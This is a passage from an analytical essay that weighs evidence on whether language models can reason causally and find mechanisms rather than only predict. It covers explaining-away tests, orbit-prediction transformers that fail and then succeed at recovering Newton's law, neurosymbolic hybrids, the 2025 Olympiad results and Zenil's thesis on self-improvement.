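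Newer models seem to do better. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) reports explaining away in 27 of 30 LLMs, and in 24 of them it was stronger than in people. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) replaced the variable names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig" and inserted irrelevant sentences. The added text weakened explaining away in many models, but asking them to reason step by step largely restored it. The models could not have succeeded with meaningless names by recalling facts about religion and cities.

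Small models do worse on the same test. In *Caliper* (2026), which covers five open models with up to 14 billion parameters, anonymous variable names cut accuracy on questions about interventions from 61.8% to 54.2%. The questions had yes-or-no answers, so even the higher score was not far above chance. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), most researchers attribute recent gains on such benchmarks to better completion of causal-sounding text, and performance still falls sharply when the variables are renamed. That account fits the small models' results well, but it fits poorly with what Dettki, Wu and Rehder found.

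All these tests give the model the causal relations between variables, so they show whether it can use a causal graph. Zenil criticized Pearl's calculus for starting from a graph that someone else has supplied, and he claims that LLMs cannot find the mechanism themselves.

### Finding the law behind the data

Vafa, Chang and colleagues at Harvard and MIT (2025) tested something closer to that claim in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a sample of the gravitational forces and looked for a formula that matched its force predictions. They found a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. In one formula, the force depended on the mass of one body and not on distance.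 The same procedure recovered Newton's law when the researchers gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities.

This is the best experimental support for Zenil's distinction between prediction and mechanism, and a modern counterpart to the epicycles. However, the network was not an LLM: it had about 109 million parameters and was trained only on orbits.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) traced the failure to design choices. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two arbitrary words. Liu's team entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent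 positions, it learned to represent Newton's forces internally.

The network was still learning only to predict the next position. Prediction can therefore produce a mechanism, and the general claim that it yields only statistics is false. But the result also illustrates what Zenil and colleagues say about where the structure comes from. When the researchers reduced the number of past positions the network could use, they already knew that Newton's law needs only the current and previous positions to determine the next one. The result doesn't show whether an LLM would arrive at such a restriction unaided, which is a harder question.

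### Open problems and hybrid systems

By June 2026 Zenil had moved somewhat closer to the deep-learning school, which expects pattern matching and more data to produce general intelligence. He told Nautilus that he used to stand between that school and those who regard LLMs as parrots, but now thought the deep-learning school was "more right than I believed at the beginning". He said that LLMs compress "a model of the world" and can do some very basic abstract reasoning. But in the same interview he said that once they run out of things they have seen before, "they're unable to do anything new".

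That last remark is hard to reconcile with recent mathematics. Nautilus opens its article with Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur who used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, a 60-year-old question about primitive sets (sets of whole numbers in which none divides another). ChatGPT supplied the main idea, and mathematicians verified it. The model had no earlier solution to repeat. Even if it recombined known techniques, most human proofs do the same.

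Zenil answers that the systems now solving such problems "are no longer LLMs on their own", because their developers have connected them to symbolic software, as he had long recommended. The abstract of the later paper also says that frontier developers are adopting neurosymbolic approaches. It gives Fable and Astra as examples, presumably Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Neither was among the 26 models he and his co-authors measured.

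Developers have given LLMs access to code interpreters and proof checkers, and to that extent Zenil's advice was good. Independent evidence also shows that explicit search remains valuable. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compared LLMs with specialized symbolic tools at writing programs that meet a formal specification. Across four kinds of task, the symbolic tools did about as well as GPT-5 or better, and on less powerful hardware. GPT-5 had only one attempt at each problem, however, and it is now more than a year old. The researchers also paired a Qwen model with a symbolic verifier and let it try repeatedly, but this hybrid solved fewer problems than the symbolic tools in every category, so joining a network to a checker is not enough by itself.

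The success of frontier systems would confirm Zenil's prediction only if their symbolic parts were responsible for it. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad suggests that they often are not. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI said that its model had used no tools. A year earlier, DeepMind's AlphaProof had needed the formal language Lean, in which software checks every step. So within a year LLMs had improved at this kind of proof without the symbolic component.

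Both companies credited reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives rewards for good answers. Because these models were not trained on next-token prediction alone, their Olympiad results do not refute Zenil's narrow point about that objective. The results are harder to reconcile with his measurements of later training. In two model families, Zenil and colleagues found that instruction and reasoning training barely changed the score for program length, and they concluded that such training supplies no new inductive principle. If such training can turn a text predictor into a system that proves Olympiad theorems, measuring next-digit probabilities probably misses much of what the training adds.

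The Olympiad models could still count as "neurosymbolic", because the later paper defines symbolic model synthesis by function. Any system that builds explicit mechanisms, derives consequences from them and tests those consequences qualifies, even if it is a single neural network. This definition is sensible for an engineer who cares about what a system can do, but it changes the prediction. A tool-free proof can count against the original claim that LLMs need symbolic software to reason about mechanisms. Under the functional definition, the claim becomes that systems that reason about mechanisms perform symbolic model synthesis, which is close to true by definition, so no success by an LLM could refute it.

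Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that LLMs produce plausible explanations from learned associations and do not check them against reality. They make an exception for LLMs that work with other systems, "which only proves the point". But the exception would prove the point only if the LLM failed without those systems.

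Zenil and colleagues also have a thesis about self-improvement: a system that trains repeatedly on its own output distribution cannot keep making externally verifiable discoveries in changing domains without independent evaluation or something equivalent to building mechanisms. They say that a system that managed this without either would refute them. They suggest testing this in a family of environments whose surface statistics change while the underlying mechanisms share reusable parts.

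Anyone with access to the training process can check one half of this test, whether proof checkers, experiments or other outside evidence correct the model. Current reasoning models do receive such correction, so their achievements are not a counterexample to the thesis about self-improvement. The condition about mechanisms is weaker, because if a system kept making discoveries, Zenil could infer from its success that it must have been building mechanisms internally, and it would no longer count as a counterexample. To prevent this, researchers would have to decide whether a network contains a mechanism before they see how well it performs. The force test that Vafa's team used on the orbit model is one way to do this, at least where the true law is already known.
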